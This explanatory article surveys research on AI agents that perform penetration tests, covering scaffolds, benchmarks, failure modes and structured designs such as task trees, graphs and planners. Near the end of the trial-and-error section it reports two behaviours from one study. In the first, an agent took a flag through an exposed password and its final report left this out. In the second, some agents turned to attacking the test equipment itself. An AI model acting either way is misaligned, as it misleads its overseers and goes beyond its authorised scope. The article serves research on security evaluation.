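# AI agents in penetration testing: trial and error, structured reconnaissance, and the limits set by cost

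## What a penetration test is and how AI agents came to do it

A penetration test is an authorised, bounded attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses and report them to the owner. Testers use the same tools and techniques as a real attacker. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares a test to a visit to the doctor, where finding high blood pressure early allows treatment before any harm is done. Since about 2023, some of the testing has been done by programs built on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

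Penetration testing is much older than these programs. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists what a system's owner can hope to learn from a test: how well the system withstands realistic attacks, how skilled an intruder would have to be, what further defences would help, and whether staff notice and respond to an attack. Most tests involve looking for combinations of weaknesses, on one or more machines, that give more access than any single weakness would.

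A vulnerability scan is cheaper and less thorough than a penetration test. The scanner is a program that compares the software it finds on a network with a database of known flaws and lists possible weaknesses, many of which are false alarms. A penetration tester tries to exploit these weaknesses to find out whether they are real and how far an intruder could get through them. This takes skilled labour and carries risk, because it involves real attacks, often on systems in daily use. NIST warns that a test may damage a system or put it out of action, and that experienced testers can reduce this risk but not eliminate it. For these reasons, it advises scanning regularly and running a full penetration test perhaps once a year.

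Permission separates a penetration test from a crime, since both use the same techniques. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes hacking as exploiting weaknesses to gain unauthorised access, disrupt operations or extract information. It defines penetration testing as "authorised experts or AI systems" simulating such attacks so that the owner can fix the weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. The 2008 guide was written with only human testers in mind.

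### Authorisation and scope

The owner's management gives the permission and documents it before any testing begins. Scope is the set of systems and actions that the permission covers. Practitioners often divide it into a narrower scope, which defines what the testers will test, and rules of engagement, which define how they will test it, as the Penetration Testing Execution Standard does in *Pre-engagement Interactions*. A tester who neglects these steps may end up with an unhappy customer or in legal trouble.

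The document that NIST recommends lists the permitted machines by network address, along with forbidden ones, such as a payroll database that the business cannot risk losing. If part of the network belongs to another company, that company must usually consent in writing as well. The document should specify prohibited activities, such as creating or changing files, "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation". It should also set out what the testers do if they find a real intruder, and name a person to consult when they are unsure what they are authorised to do. Some tests are covert, meaning that the owner's IT staff do not know about them, but upper management always does. In Britain, government departments and operators of critical national infrastructure can use the CHECK scheme, under which companies assured by the NCSC carry out authorised tests.

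The budget limits a penetration test from the start. In an example from the Penetration Testing Execution Standard, a customer offers $100,000 to have 100 network addresses tested, or $1,000 each. That rate makes sense only at that volume, and a common mistake is to charge the same rate for jobs of other sizes.

### The phases of a test

NIST divides a penetration test into four phases (planning, discovery, attack and reporting), while *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) names six. The two schemes differ mostly in their labels, and five phases are enough to describe the work after planning.

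During reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target, such as which machines respond and what software they run. They gain entry by using a weakness to get a first foothold. In privilege escalation, they turn an ordinary user's access into something closer to an administrator's. In lateral movement, they use one computer to reach others that an outsider could not reach directly. Their report tells the owner what they found, how serious it is and how to fix it.

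Testers seldom go through these steps just once and in order. A successful attack often gains only limited access, and the tester then looks around again from there, which is why NIST's diagram of the process has an arrow from attack back to discovery. After a failed attack, the tester tries another weakness. Much of the work therefore consists of trying something, reading the result and deciding what to try next. Researchers set out to hand this cycle over to language models.

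### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large collections of text to interpret and generate language and program code. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers bill for its use by the token. The text that goes into the model for a single response is its context, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Even an important discovery has no influence on the next response once it has dropped out of the context.

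*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) distinguishes a context window's official limit from its effective limit, the length past which the model's reasoning gets worse. Engineers call this decline context rot. The effective limit is often much smaller than the official one, so a large window does not solve the problem. Longer contexts also cost more money. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that tool results pile up over a long task until they either fill the window or add to the cost without helping the agent.

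A language model on its own takes in one text and returns another. An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses an action, sees the result and continues without a person at each step. In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a loop of observing, reasoning and acting that may repeat many times before the agent produces a final output. They also rightly object that researchers use the word "agent" inconsistently, in some papers for one model with a few tools and in others for a team of models with separate planners and critics.

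The model cannot run tools itself, so it relies on a scaffold, the software around it. The scaffold gives the model a description of the available tools, runs the ones it requests and puts the output into the next context. It also stores notes and controls what the model sees next. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a scaffold changes the scale and complexity of the model's inputs so much that nobody should infer an agent's behaviour from the bare model's answers to questions. The same caution applies to skill, because a penetration test score depends on both the model and the scaffold, and changing either can change the score.

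### What researchers test agents on

Researchers cannot lawfully test an agent on strangers' networks, so they mostly use targets built for practice. The smallest is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable target. Security competitions supply these tasks ready-made, and a computer can mark them, which helps explain why they dominated the early research. He et al. think these tasks overstate the agents' ability. A capture-the-flag task typically presents one known target with no active defences, whereas a real attacker must first find the vulnerable machine and then work against live controls.

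Attacking a whole vulnerable machine is a longer exercise. Training platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub offer these machines, graded by difficulty. A learner has to find out what is running on the machine, get in, and often gain further privileges. The harder machines contain what testers call rabbit holes, services that look vulnerable but lead nowhere.

A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a long attack can run safely. Cyber ranges come closest to a real engagement because the agent must discover its targets and link one weakness to the next. They are laborious to build, so few scenarios exist, and He and colleagues therefore consider statistical comparisons between systems on them unreliable.

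### From adviser to operator

*PENTESTGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the study that opened the field, tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard on thirteen machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub. The model proposed each step, and a professional tester carried it out and described the result to the model, which then proposed the next. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they were plainly wrong, unless an instruction would have worked on an older version of a tool. They could not use general-purpose vulnerability scanners, since the aim was to measure what the models could do themselves.

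Earlier benchmarks mostly recorded whether the final break-in succeeded. Deng and colleagues divided the standard solution for each machine into steps, 182 in all, to give credit for partial progress. They had three certified testers attempt the machines independently to check the division.

| Model | Machines completed (of 13) | Sub-tasks, easy machines (of 77) | Sub-tasks, medium (of 71) | Sub-tasks, hard (of 34) | All sub-tasks (of 182) |
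|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 24 | 13 | 5 | 42 |
| Bard | 2 | 29 | 16 | 5 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 5 | 55 | 30 | 10 | 95 |

GPT-4 completed just over half of the sub-tasks but only five of the machines, four of them easy and one medium. On the two hard machines, it completed ten of the 34 sub-tasks and finished neither machine. The models were good at operating common tools, interpreting the output and spotting flaws in source code, but they could not reliably connect the steps.

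Deng and colleagues examined 195 trials to find out why. The most common cause of failure, with 74 cases, was lost context, meaning that the model no longer had access to earlier results when it needed them. False commands, including calls to tools that do not exist, came next with 55. (A trial could fail for several reasons, so the counts add up to more than 195.) Human testers tend to survey the whole target before examining one part in depth, but the models focused on their latest findings and kept working on the latest service until they had exhausted it. Meanwhile, older findings dropped out of the context window, so this habit and the loss of context made each other worse. The models also spent a lot of effort guessing passwords by brute force, which they proposed 235 times where the standard solution did not use it.

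Some of this is dated. The paper gives GPT-4's context window as 32,000 tokens in one passage and 8,000 in another, and both figures are small now. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000 and then to a million, so lack of room explains less than it did in 2023. Context rot is a separate problem that a larger window does not fix.

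PentestGPT, the system that gave the paper its name, was an attempt to fix these faults with structure. It divided the job among three sessions of a language model. One kept the overall plan as a task tree, a branching list of goals and sub-goals. Another worked out the detailed steps for the current goal, and the third condensed the output of the tools. A person still carried out the steps and could correct the tree by hand. On the thirteen machines, PentestGPT completed 58.6 per cent more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. Deng and colleagues then tried it on ten active HackTheBox machines, where it solved four for $131.50 in model fees, or about $33 per success. In a capture-the-flag competition, it came 24th among 248 teams.

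AI systems soon began running commands themselves instead of relying on a person to type them. In a review of 81 papers, He and colleagues date the first such systems to 2023 and 2024. An early one, hackingBuddyGPT, tried to gain higher privileges on a machine over a live connection in 2023. By 2024 the approach was common. It worked well enough on short tests, but on long ones the accumulated output degraded the model's reasoning, much as it had when a person typed the commands. From 2024 some designers split the work among several agents so that each had less to keep track of. From 2025 others trained models directly on the task, rewarding them whenever they captured a flag or gained full control of a machine. The literature grew from two papers in 2023 to 37 in 2025.

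Little in the basic loop is specific to security. A general coding agent, the kind programmers use to edit files and run tests, already has a command line and a scaffold, and can read an error and try again, so in principle it can attempt a penetration test without adaptation. Designers of purpose-built systems therefore have to show that the extra structure is worth adding.

In 2023, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 under the same procedure raised the number of completed sub-tasks from 42 to 95, and PentestGPT's structure then increased that number by more than half. Better models and added structure both cost money, as does every failed attempt. How far can an agent get by trial and error before its budget runs out, and which takes it further, structure or a better model?

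## Trial and error: issuing a command, reading the result, trying again

An agent issues a command, reads the output and adjusts its next command. It repeats this trial-and-error loop until something stops it. Each pass is a round.

*LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) describes a simple version. Its system, hackingBuddyGPT, attempts privilege escalation from an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine. In each round, the scaffold sends the model a prompt with the goal, the account's name and password, the two available actions (running a command, or testing a username and password) and a record of earlier commands and their output. The model returns one action without explanation. The scaffold carries it out on the target and adds the output to the record for the next round. When the record exceeds its size limit, the scaffold cuts part of it.

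Other scaffolds differ in the details. Erdem's *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) had models write out their reasoning and name the phase of the attack with each command. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) let the model request several actions at once and counted them as a single round. The model does not always get a command's output back. Erdem's scaffold cut off any command that ran for more than five minutes, and it blocked about fourteen dangerous commands and returned a warning instead.

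To see how the loop works, suppose an agent must find out who captained a certain ship in 1912 and can only pass written slips to a clerk in an archive. It asks for the crew list. The clerk writes back that requests must state a year, so the agent adds the year. The clerk replies that the crew lists for 1912 are lost but the harbour registers survive. The agent asks for the harbour register, finds the captain's name and stops. It did not know the archive's rules in advance, but it learned from each failed request what to ask next.

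Suppose the ship sailed under a different name that year. Every slip comes back marked "nothing found", which could mean a misspelling, the wrong harbour or the wrong ship. The agent may try one harbour after another until it runs out of slips.

### How a run ends

A run can end when the model succeeds, wrongly judges that it has succeeded, gives up, or reaches a limit on rounds, time or money. Whether a wrong judgment can end the run depends on who checks the result. Happe and colleagues stopped a run when the agent gained administrator access or after 60 rounds, regardless of the model's own judgment. Normann and colleagues checked for success by placing a new random secret for each run in a file that only an administrator could read. A client's network contains no such secret, so in a real penetration test the agent or a person has to judge when the work is done.

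In March 2026 Erdem tested four small or older models on a deliberately vulnerable machine with three services that were easy to break into, and let the models decide when the attack was complete. He ran each model 100 times, with a limit of 25 rounds per run. Alibaba's qwen2.5-coder declared the attack complete too early in 52 of its runs, typically after breaking into one or two of the services. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached the limit without finishing in 23 of its runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had 39 runs fail because Anthropic's servers were overloaded. An earlier draft of the paper counted these as refusals by the model, which Erdem corrected after rechecking the logs.

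Agents seem to give up much less often than they used to. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, a 2026 study of security incident analysis, a related defensive task, reports that GPT-4o abandoned 25.8 per cent of questions and GPT-5 only 0.44 per cent. The older models typically quit after four or five failed attempts. GPT-5 still failed on 19.3 per cent of the questions, mostly by giving a wrong answer.

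### Guessing, scanning and learning

The trial-and-error loop differs from brute-force guessing because any result can change what the agent does next. A brute-force program works through a long, fixed list of possible passwords, so a failed guess has no effect on the next one. An agent can run such a program as one of its commands, in which case the whole list takes up a single round of the loop.

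A scanner follows a fixed list of checks. Happe and colleagues point out that rule-based tools can miss a program installed in an unusual place and cannot use a password mentioned in a stored email. Of two tools that also attempt the break-in automatically, one succeeded on two of the study's twelve machines and the other on one. But a tool with a fixed list reliably goes through it, whereas the language models did not consistently run the survey tools that a human tester would start with.

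An agent also does not learn from a run the way a person does. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, do not change during the run. The agent keeps a lesson only while it is in the context or the scaffold's notes, and the next run starts without it unless someone carries the notes over. The human tester in Happe and colleagues' study solved one machine partly by recognising a password from an earlier one. The agent could not have done this because it started fresh on each machine.

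Erdem's runs suggest that a model's behavior can depend heavily on how much of its history the scaffold keeps, though this cannot explain all the differences between models. The qwen model, which had its whole history, found a password on one service and tried it on another in 57 of 100 runs. Claude and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had only about the last five exchanges and never did this. GPT-4o-mini had the same short history but did it in 49 runs.

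### An early comparison with a human tester

Happe and colleagues first posted their study in 2023, and the figures here come from the version a journal accepted in October 2025. They built twelve virtual machines, each with one weakness, such as a password left in a file. The human tester, who had seven years' experience, was given about five minutes per machine, internet access and a free choice of tools. Happe and colleagues also tried giving a hint about the kind of weakness to look for.

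| Tester or model | Machines solved (of 12) | With a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human tester | 9 | 11 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a running summary | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a record of commands | 4 | 8 |
| Llama3-70b, with a record of commands | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, with a record of commands | 2 | 6 |
| Llama3-8b, with a record of commands | 0 | 2 |

GPT-4-Turbo did twice as well when, after every command, it rewrote a short list of what it knew about the machine. The list included possible next steps as well as facts. GPT-4-Turbo also succeeded on eight machines with a much longer record and a limit of 120 rounds, at about seven times the cost. The list did not help the weaker models.

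Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's results comparable to a human's, but one person and twelve short exercises are little evidence for that claim. Erdem notes that they also ran each model only once per machine.

The differences in how the human and the models worked are more informative than their scores. The human issued few commands and spent longer on the results, entering only twelve commands in five minutes on machines that proved too hard, for example. GPT-4-Turbo took 1.5 seconds on average to produce its next command. The human struggled with syntax and with finding the right command, while the models often failed to use what they had found. Several times, GPT-3.5-Turbo displayed a file that contained the administrator's password. It picked out the password and searched for it in the same file, but never tried to log in with it.

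### Which errors another attempt can fix

Trial and error works well for fixing a command with the wrong syntax or a missing detail, because the error message often shows what is wrong. *Construction and Evaluation of LLM-based agents for Semi-Autonomous penetration testing* (Kobayashi, Fuchi and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from one HackTheBox machine officially rated "Easy". GPT-4o wrote the plans and commands, a smaller Google model summarised the output, and a person decided whether to run each command. The system also criticised and revised its own drafts. Its first plan targeted only one of the machine's two open services, and the revision added the other. When a command lacked the right username and password, the system filled them in after an error. It usually got single commands right on the first try, but tasks that needed several commands failed several times before the system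 looked up instructions on the web and corrected itself.

Searching the machine's files went much worse. The system chose suitable tools but made little use of the machine's directory and file names, so the search took extensive trial and error. The search was the only part of the test that the system did not complete on its own. It could not look the information up on the web or in its store of reference documents, because the information existed only on the target.

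Kobayashi and colleagues give only a qualitative evaluation, without success rates or comparisons with other systems. They suggest giving each phase of the attack its own agent and keeping information in a knowledge graph, which records the things found and the relations between them. They did not test either idea.

The models that Happe and colleagues studied often failed to act on error messages. GPT-3.5-Turbo kept trying to use an administrator's command despite repeated messages that its account was not allowed to. GPT-4-Turbo downloaded a useful program but failed to start it because of a small difference in a name, which it did not correct. All the models repeated nearly identical commands. They also often added an instruction to discard error messages, which removed information they needed to correct their next attempt.

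Some actions produce no useful output at the time. In one run, GPT-4-Turbo altered a file that the machine would run with administrator privileges, but the change would take effect only when a scheduled job next ran. The model tried to use the new access in rounds 22 to 25, before the job had run, and then turned to other ideas. The access was available by round 60, but the model had not checked again. The human tester handled the same kind of delay by setting up a file that would change once the job had run, and watching it.

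A wrong theory of the target is harder to correct, because every failure can look like a mistake in the details. *MazeRunner* (2026) treats trial and error as inevitable when the tester has no inside knowledge of the target. But as failures at one task accumulate in the context, the model increasingly concentrates on that task and invents redundant new ones. Better memory alone would not solve this. In the stalled runs of an older system that *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) examines, the agent usually had the earlier evidence but was limited by how it chose and committed to a theory.

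He et al. find that single agents often retry failed actions without diagnosing the cause, which wastes much of their budget. They describe one system, VulnBot, that checks whether a tool or the strategy was at fault and recovers differently in each case.

A scaffold can also interrupt the repetition. Erdem's scaffold sent the model a message to stop repeating itself and move on if three responses in a row began identically. None of the 400 runs ended stuck in a loop, but that may be due more to the scaffold than to the models.

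### How newer agents behave during a run

Newer models make much better use of the loop. Normann and colleagues returned to the twelve Linux exercises and ran each model ten times on each exercise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved all 120 runs within 20 rounds, and two-thirds of them within five. The comparison with GPT-4-Turbo's eight machines in 60 rounds is not exact, because a round could now include several commands, but the improvement is far too large for that to explain it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 solved 52.5 per cent of its runs within 20 rounds and 92.5 per cent within 60, so most of the runs it had not solved by round 20 only needed more rounds, and a 20-round limit would have recorded them as failures.

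The most detailed recent evidence on behaviour comes from a talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, in August 2026. Underhill (2026) covered it for the trade press in *BSides 2026*. Koyalwar, the speaker, gives a more useful account in *Watching Agents Work*, though it is published by a security company, ProjectDiscovery, and the supporting data is in the talk. Koyalwar gave general-purpose models 54 deliberately vulnerable websites to break into, with no source code, hints or suggested method. The models were Anthropic's, up to Claude Opus 4.8, and four Chinese ones with downloadable weights.

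Koyalwar found that the models rarely tested a site in the order a testing manual recommends. Most successes came after the model guessed the exact weakness from something it recognised. These guesses were almost always right, and were faster and cheaper than a systematic search.

Koyalwar also read 54 failures by hand. In 46 of them, the agent had attacked the right weakness but could not complete the attack, and it had clearly failed to find the weakness in only one. In one run, the agent named the right flaw and technique three times over forty turns and did something else each time. In another, it worked out the whole attack correctly but failed because it encoded one character wrongly. In a third, it read the correct address in a file and then sent requests to a wrong one 24 times in a row. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) likewise describes agents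 that reasoned correctly about an attack and then issued a malformed command.

The loop should have fixed these errors, and it is unclear why it did not. Koyalwar puts the bottleneck at "getting from knowing to doing", but could not tell whether the models lacked the ability or the runs failed to bring it out. Two ways of measuring the split disagreed by a factor of about five. The closed models are even harder to judge because they show only a summary of their reasoning.

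Failures to find the weakness may also have been very rare because a single practice website leaves little to search. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* draws a related contrast between directed tasks, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were generally highly proficient, and a more realistic setting in which they had less direction.

An agent can capture the correct flag without doing what the test was meant to measure. Half of the successes in Koyalwar's study departed from the intended route, and 27 per cent of all successes used a genuinely different attack. In one run, the intended attack was working by turn six, but at turn eleven the model found an exposed password and used it to take the flag. The model's final report described an ordinary success and did not mention the password.

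Some agents also switched from targeting the website to targeting the equipment running the test. In each case, the model had first concluded that the equipment was part of the challenge. This happened most often when the task had no solution and the agent could not give up.

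## Structured reconnaissance: task trees, graphs and what they add

During reconnaissance, an agent finds facts it may not need until much later, such as a password on one machine that also works on another. By then, those facts may have dropped out of its context or become buried in it. Many designers therefore store part of the record outside the context, in a structure that the scaffold maintains. The agent adds to this structure as it works and later reads back only the part it needs.

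Researchers use words such as "plan", "memory", "graph" and "knowledge" loosely for these structures, and they often run together four that do different jobs.

| Structure | What it holds | Problem it is meant to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Task tree | Goals and sub-goals, each open, done or abandoned | The agent forgets untried options or stays too long with one |
| Knowledge graph | Machines, services and accounts found on this target, and how they relate | The agent loses earlier findings or fails to connect them |
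| Planner's model of actions | What each action requires and what it changes | The agent skips steps or overlooks an action that has become possible |
| Retrieval knowledge base | General reference documents, the same for every target | The model's training is out of date or short on detail |

The agent that searched for a ship's captain by passing slips to an archive clerk could have used all four. Its task tree would list the crew lists as abandoned and the harbour registers as open. Its knowledge graph would record that the ship sailed under two names. The planner's model would include the rule that requesting a register requires naming a harbour, and the knowledge base would be a general handbook on maritime archives.

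### What each structure does

The root of a task tree such as PentestGPT's is the target. When one line of attack fails, the agent can go back to the goal above it and choose another branch. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the many designs that followed and finds two drawbacks. The agent cannot easily use what it learns on one branch when it works on another, and the tree grows quickly on a large target, which makes it expensive to maintain.

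Some systems use a simpler plan, a fixed sequence of phases. This suits a test that goes smoothly, but it doesn't let the agent return to reconnaissance after gaining new access. Others, such as VulnBot, use a task graph, which links each task to those it depends on. Like a task tree, the graph records what to do and in what order.

The PTFusion system uses a knowledge graph to record machines, network ports and weaknesses, with links showing how they are related. When several tools report the same machine, the graph merges their reports into one entry. But if the model invents a finding and the scaffold stores it, later plans will rely on that mistake.

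Nie and colleagues class a knowledge graph of discovered machines as part of an agent's memory, and the retrieval of outside documents as part of its perception. The distinction matters because a knowledge graph is specific to the target but may be wrong or out of date, while a reference document may be correct but irrelevant to the target.

Peng and colleagues sort the documents in retrieval knowledge bases into instructions for particular kinds of attack, accounts of past exercises, and standard catalogues of weaknesses and techniques. A retrieval system usually returns the passages closest in meaning to the agent's query. These can include information published after the model's training ended, but a passage about similar software may not apply to the target.

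Designers often combine these structures. PentestGPT V2 attaches findings to the branches of its task tree. The system gives the model the path from the root to its current goal, but only short summaries of the other branches. If the model finds new login details, the system can reopen a dormant branch where they might be useful. Such combinations are sensible, but they make it hard to tell which part of a system is responsible for a good score.

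### A graph of possible routes

The security researcher John Lambert wrote in 2015 that "defenders think in lists; attackers think in graphs". *Thinking in Graphs* (dos Santos, 2026) applies the remark to AI agents. Two minor weaknesses can be serious together if the first provides what an attacker needs to use the second, but an ordinary agent keeps its findings in a long transcript, where the two may appear far apart. Storing the relation between them in a graph lets a database search for the whole chain.

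The test, from October 2026, used an invented company network with five machines. The graph had 48 entries, including ten findings, and 50 relations. Eight of the findings counted as confirmed. The shortest route from one medium-severity finding to control of the company's main network was a chain of eight entries. Three findings rated medium on their own became critical once the graph showed where they led.

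The graph can also help the defender. Dos Santos calculated each entry's betweenness centrality, a measure of how often the shortest routes between other entries pass through it. Fixing an entry with a high value breaks many routes. Two entries near the end of the chain had the highest values, which suggests the defender would gain more by blocking them than by fixing the weakness where the chain began.

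In dos Santos's study, using a graph cut the text the model had to read to answer one question by 98 per cent. The full record was 13,995 characters, or about 3,500 tokens at four characters per token, while the route that the database returned was about 54 tokens. Dos Santos argues from this that agents' supposed inability to chain attacks is due to the context window, and that a graph turns the problem into a database search.

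The evidence is much too weak to support that conclusion. dos Santos wrote the graph by hand, so no agent had to discover the findings or decide how they were related. The study had one run and no controlled comparison with an agent that read the same record as plain text. Such an agent might well have found the route, since 3,500 tokens would have fitted into the context windows of 2023. The 98 per cent figure also excludes the tokens an agent would use to write its findings into the graph.

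A database search is reliable only if the graph is complete, because a single missing link will make it miss a route. dos Santos acknowledges that the main open problem is getting a model to fill in the graph accurately from raw tool output, and labels the gains expected from adding the graph to an existing agent as projections.

### Planning from possible actions

Classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, describes a situation as a set of facts, S. Each action has preconditions, P, and effects, E, which hold afterwards. An action is possible when every fact in P is also in S. In the simplest case, where actions only add facts, taking an action produces the situation S ∪ E, the old facts together with the new ones. A planner searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a situation containing the goal.

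A complete planner is guaranteed to find a way to the goal if the described actions can reach it. But the method traditionally requires someone to state every effect of those actions in advance. A penetration tester cannot do this, because testers run scans to learn what they don't already know.

*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem by leaving some effects blank until the action has run. Its system, CheckMate, starts with the known facts about the target and lists the actions that are possible or that lead towards others. A language model chooses one and an agent carries it out. The system then translates the output into facts, using a language model where the output is irregular, and the planner works out what has become possible. The language model still makes choices but no longer has to keep track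 of all the options.

Before testing CheckMate, Wang and colleagues compared existing systems on 120 targets drawn at random from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable applications. They disguised the targets so that models could not recognise them by name. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, did much better than four systems built for penetration testing. Two other coding agents with different models did not, so general coding agents are not always strong at this task. When they replaced either Claude Code or Sonnet 4.5 and kept the other, the new combination did not confirm an exploitable weakness on any target.

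Claude Code was nevertheless erratic. It might scan a target thoroughly in one run and superficially in the next, or download a promising program and then abandon it for an unrelated idea. On one target, it took 26 steps where CheckMate took three. Its first scan hit a permissions error that a small correction would have fixed, but it gave up on the scan and wrote more complicated substitutes.

CheckMate reached an interactive session on the target in 88 per cent of its attempts, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved success rates by over 20 per cent compared with Claude Code. On 20 targets that both systems could break into, CheckMate cost $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes on average, 53 and 54 per cent less than Claude Code. It was also more consistent, succeeding in all three attempts at every task, while Claude Code did so on only 75 per cent of the tasks.

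Wang and colleagues also tried two more familiar structures with Claude Code. One version could search a knowledge base describing more than 14,000 modules and templates for security tools. Another kept a structured plan in a file and updated it after every command, much as a system with a task tree would. Every version broke in at least once, so the comparison was about cost, time and consistency. The additions could make Claude Code more efficient, but CheckMate was cheaper and faster than either version.

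This is good evidence that planning can make an agent steadier, but CheckMate also has a library of prepared actions for specialised tools, and the system only has to fill in details such as the target's address. Wang and colleagues did not test the planner without the library, so some of the gain may come from having fewer commands to write. The targets suited such a library because they were single applications with publicly known flaws. The planner's guarantee covers only the actions in its model, and it cannot propose an attack that the model doesn't describe.

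### Incalmo and networks of several machines

On a single application, an agent can often use a finding soon after making it. On a network, it may find a password on one machine, use it on a second, and need a route back through the first to bring out the data. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines each to test agents on this kind of work. They modelled some of the networks on real incidents, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

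In their system, also called Incalmo, the language model chooses high-level tasks, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and conventional programs carry them out. One service records the machines and network services found so far, serving as a knowledge graph. A second searches that record for possible routes to a given machine, much as a planner would. The model can query both services instead of keeping everything in its context.

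The baseline was a plain command line with instructions co-written with a security expert. It was the strongest existing approach in a preliminary test on ten networks. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 4 and had five attempts at each network, with 75 minutes per attempt.

| Result | Incalmo (of 40 networks) | Plain command line (of 40 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one key asset in at least one attempt | 37 | 3 |
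| Reached at least one key asset in all five attempts | 28 | 0 |
| Reached every key asset over the five attempts combined | 9 | 0 |

A key asset was an important machine or a set of sensitive data. The figure of 37 therefore counts networks in which Incalmo got a key asset at least once, which is much less than a complete penetration test requires. Even so, the gap between Incalmo and the plain agent is very large, and a difference in models cannot explain it. The plain agent never collected more than 24 per cent of a network's key assets.

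In the logs from the ten preliminary networks, between 47 and 90 per cent of the plain agent's work was irrelevant to the attack, depending on the model and network. The agent also carried out between 6 and 41 per cent of the relevant tasks incorrectly. In one run, it issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of context. One command alone returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

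Singer and colleagues then tested Incalmo with parts removed, running ten models on the same ten networks. No model succeeded on any network without the high-level tasks. Without access to the record and the route search, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks than with the full system. This evidence suggests that the high-level tasks, which gave the models reliable ways to act, contributed more than the record did.

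However, neither test isolates the component it removes. When Singer and colleagues removed the high-level tasks, they limited the model to 19 predefined low-level actions, whereas a plain agent can write its own commands. When they removed the record and route search, they removed them only for the model. The programs that carried out its tasks still used both, so the drop of one to five networks probably understates the record's value.

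Another experiment suggests that execution matters. Singer and colleagues replaced the conventional programs with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, each limited to ten interactions per task. With all the programs replaced, the system failed on all three networks they tried. With only one replaced, it could still succeed on all three, depending on which program it was. When many steps depend on one another, an agent must carry out each one very reliably, and remembering earlier steps perfectly does not prevent it from getting the next command wrong.

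The model also did not always use the structure it had. In many runs it never queried the route search for further paths, although it could have, and in some it stopped after taking one asset. The three networks on which Incalmo failed required scans from both inside and outside the network, and the model did not seem to account for possible differences between the results. None of the networks had active defenders, and all the weaknesses were of known kinds.

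Newer models need less of this help. Anthropic's *AI models are showing a greater ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities* (2026) describes tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only an ordinary command line and standard tools, succeeded on a minority of nine such networks. In two of five attempts, it extracted all the simulated personal data from the copy of the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 did not do this in any of its five attempts. But on five of the nine networks, Sonnet 4.5 made no progress without Incalmo's toolkit.

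### Web tasks with the model held fixed

Designers often test a new system with a newer model than their rivals used, so an improvement could come from the system or the model. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by running 13 open-source penetration testing systems and two general coding agents on the same model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. They selected the tasks from a public set of web challenges made by the security company XBOW. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 logs.

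The April 2026 results did not favour elaborate designs. Three of the top six systems on easy and medium tasks used a single agent. Peng and colleagues suggest that better models have reduced the shortage of context that teams of agents were meant to solve, while each handover can still lose information. Teams had an advantage on hard tasks, where most used fewer tokens per call because each agent saw only its own part of the work.

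A single-agent system can still be structured. Peng and colleagues define an agent as a model with its own role, context and authority to make decisions, and they class Incalmo as a single-agent system. Their result is therefore evidence against dividing the work among several models, but it provides little evidence about whether one model benefits from a record outside its context.

Peng and colleagues found that memory was one of the main influences on performance, and that poor memory management made some of the multi-agent systems worse. A summary saves space by leaving things out, so the system must choose what to omit before it knows what will matter. In an earlier experiment that they cite, an overly simple summariser lowered the success rate of a system called EnIGMA by 2.6 per cent.

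Retrieval knowledge bases did worse. Peng and colleagues removed them from six systems, and three improved markedly. Cruiser's score rose from 42 to 57, and LuaN1aoAgent's from 83 to 90. In the logs, the retrieved passages often did not match the target and led the agent to pursue the wrong kind of attack. Adding more tools did not help much either. One system scored about the same with a reduced set as with its full set.

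The knowledge bases helped reliably when they contained tested material for a specific, known flaw. On one challenge of this type, about 57 per cent of the attempts identified the correct published flaw but failed to produce a working attack. Koyalwar saw newer models also identify flaws that they could not exploit. General documents about a flaw do little to help an agent that has already recognised it.

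The two coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with only simple instructions, ahead of most of the specialised systems. LuaN1aoAgent, which keeps its memory in a graph, beat both with or without its knowledge base. This result is compatible with the view that a record of the target helps while a general knowledge base hinders, but does not prove it, because LuaN1aoAgent differs from the coding agents in other ways.

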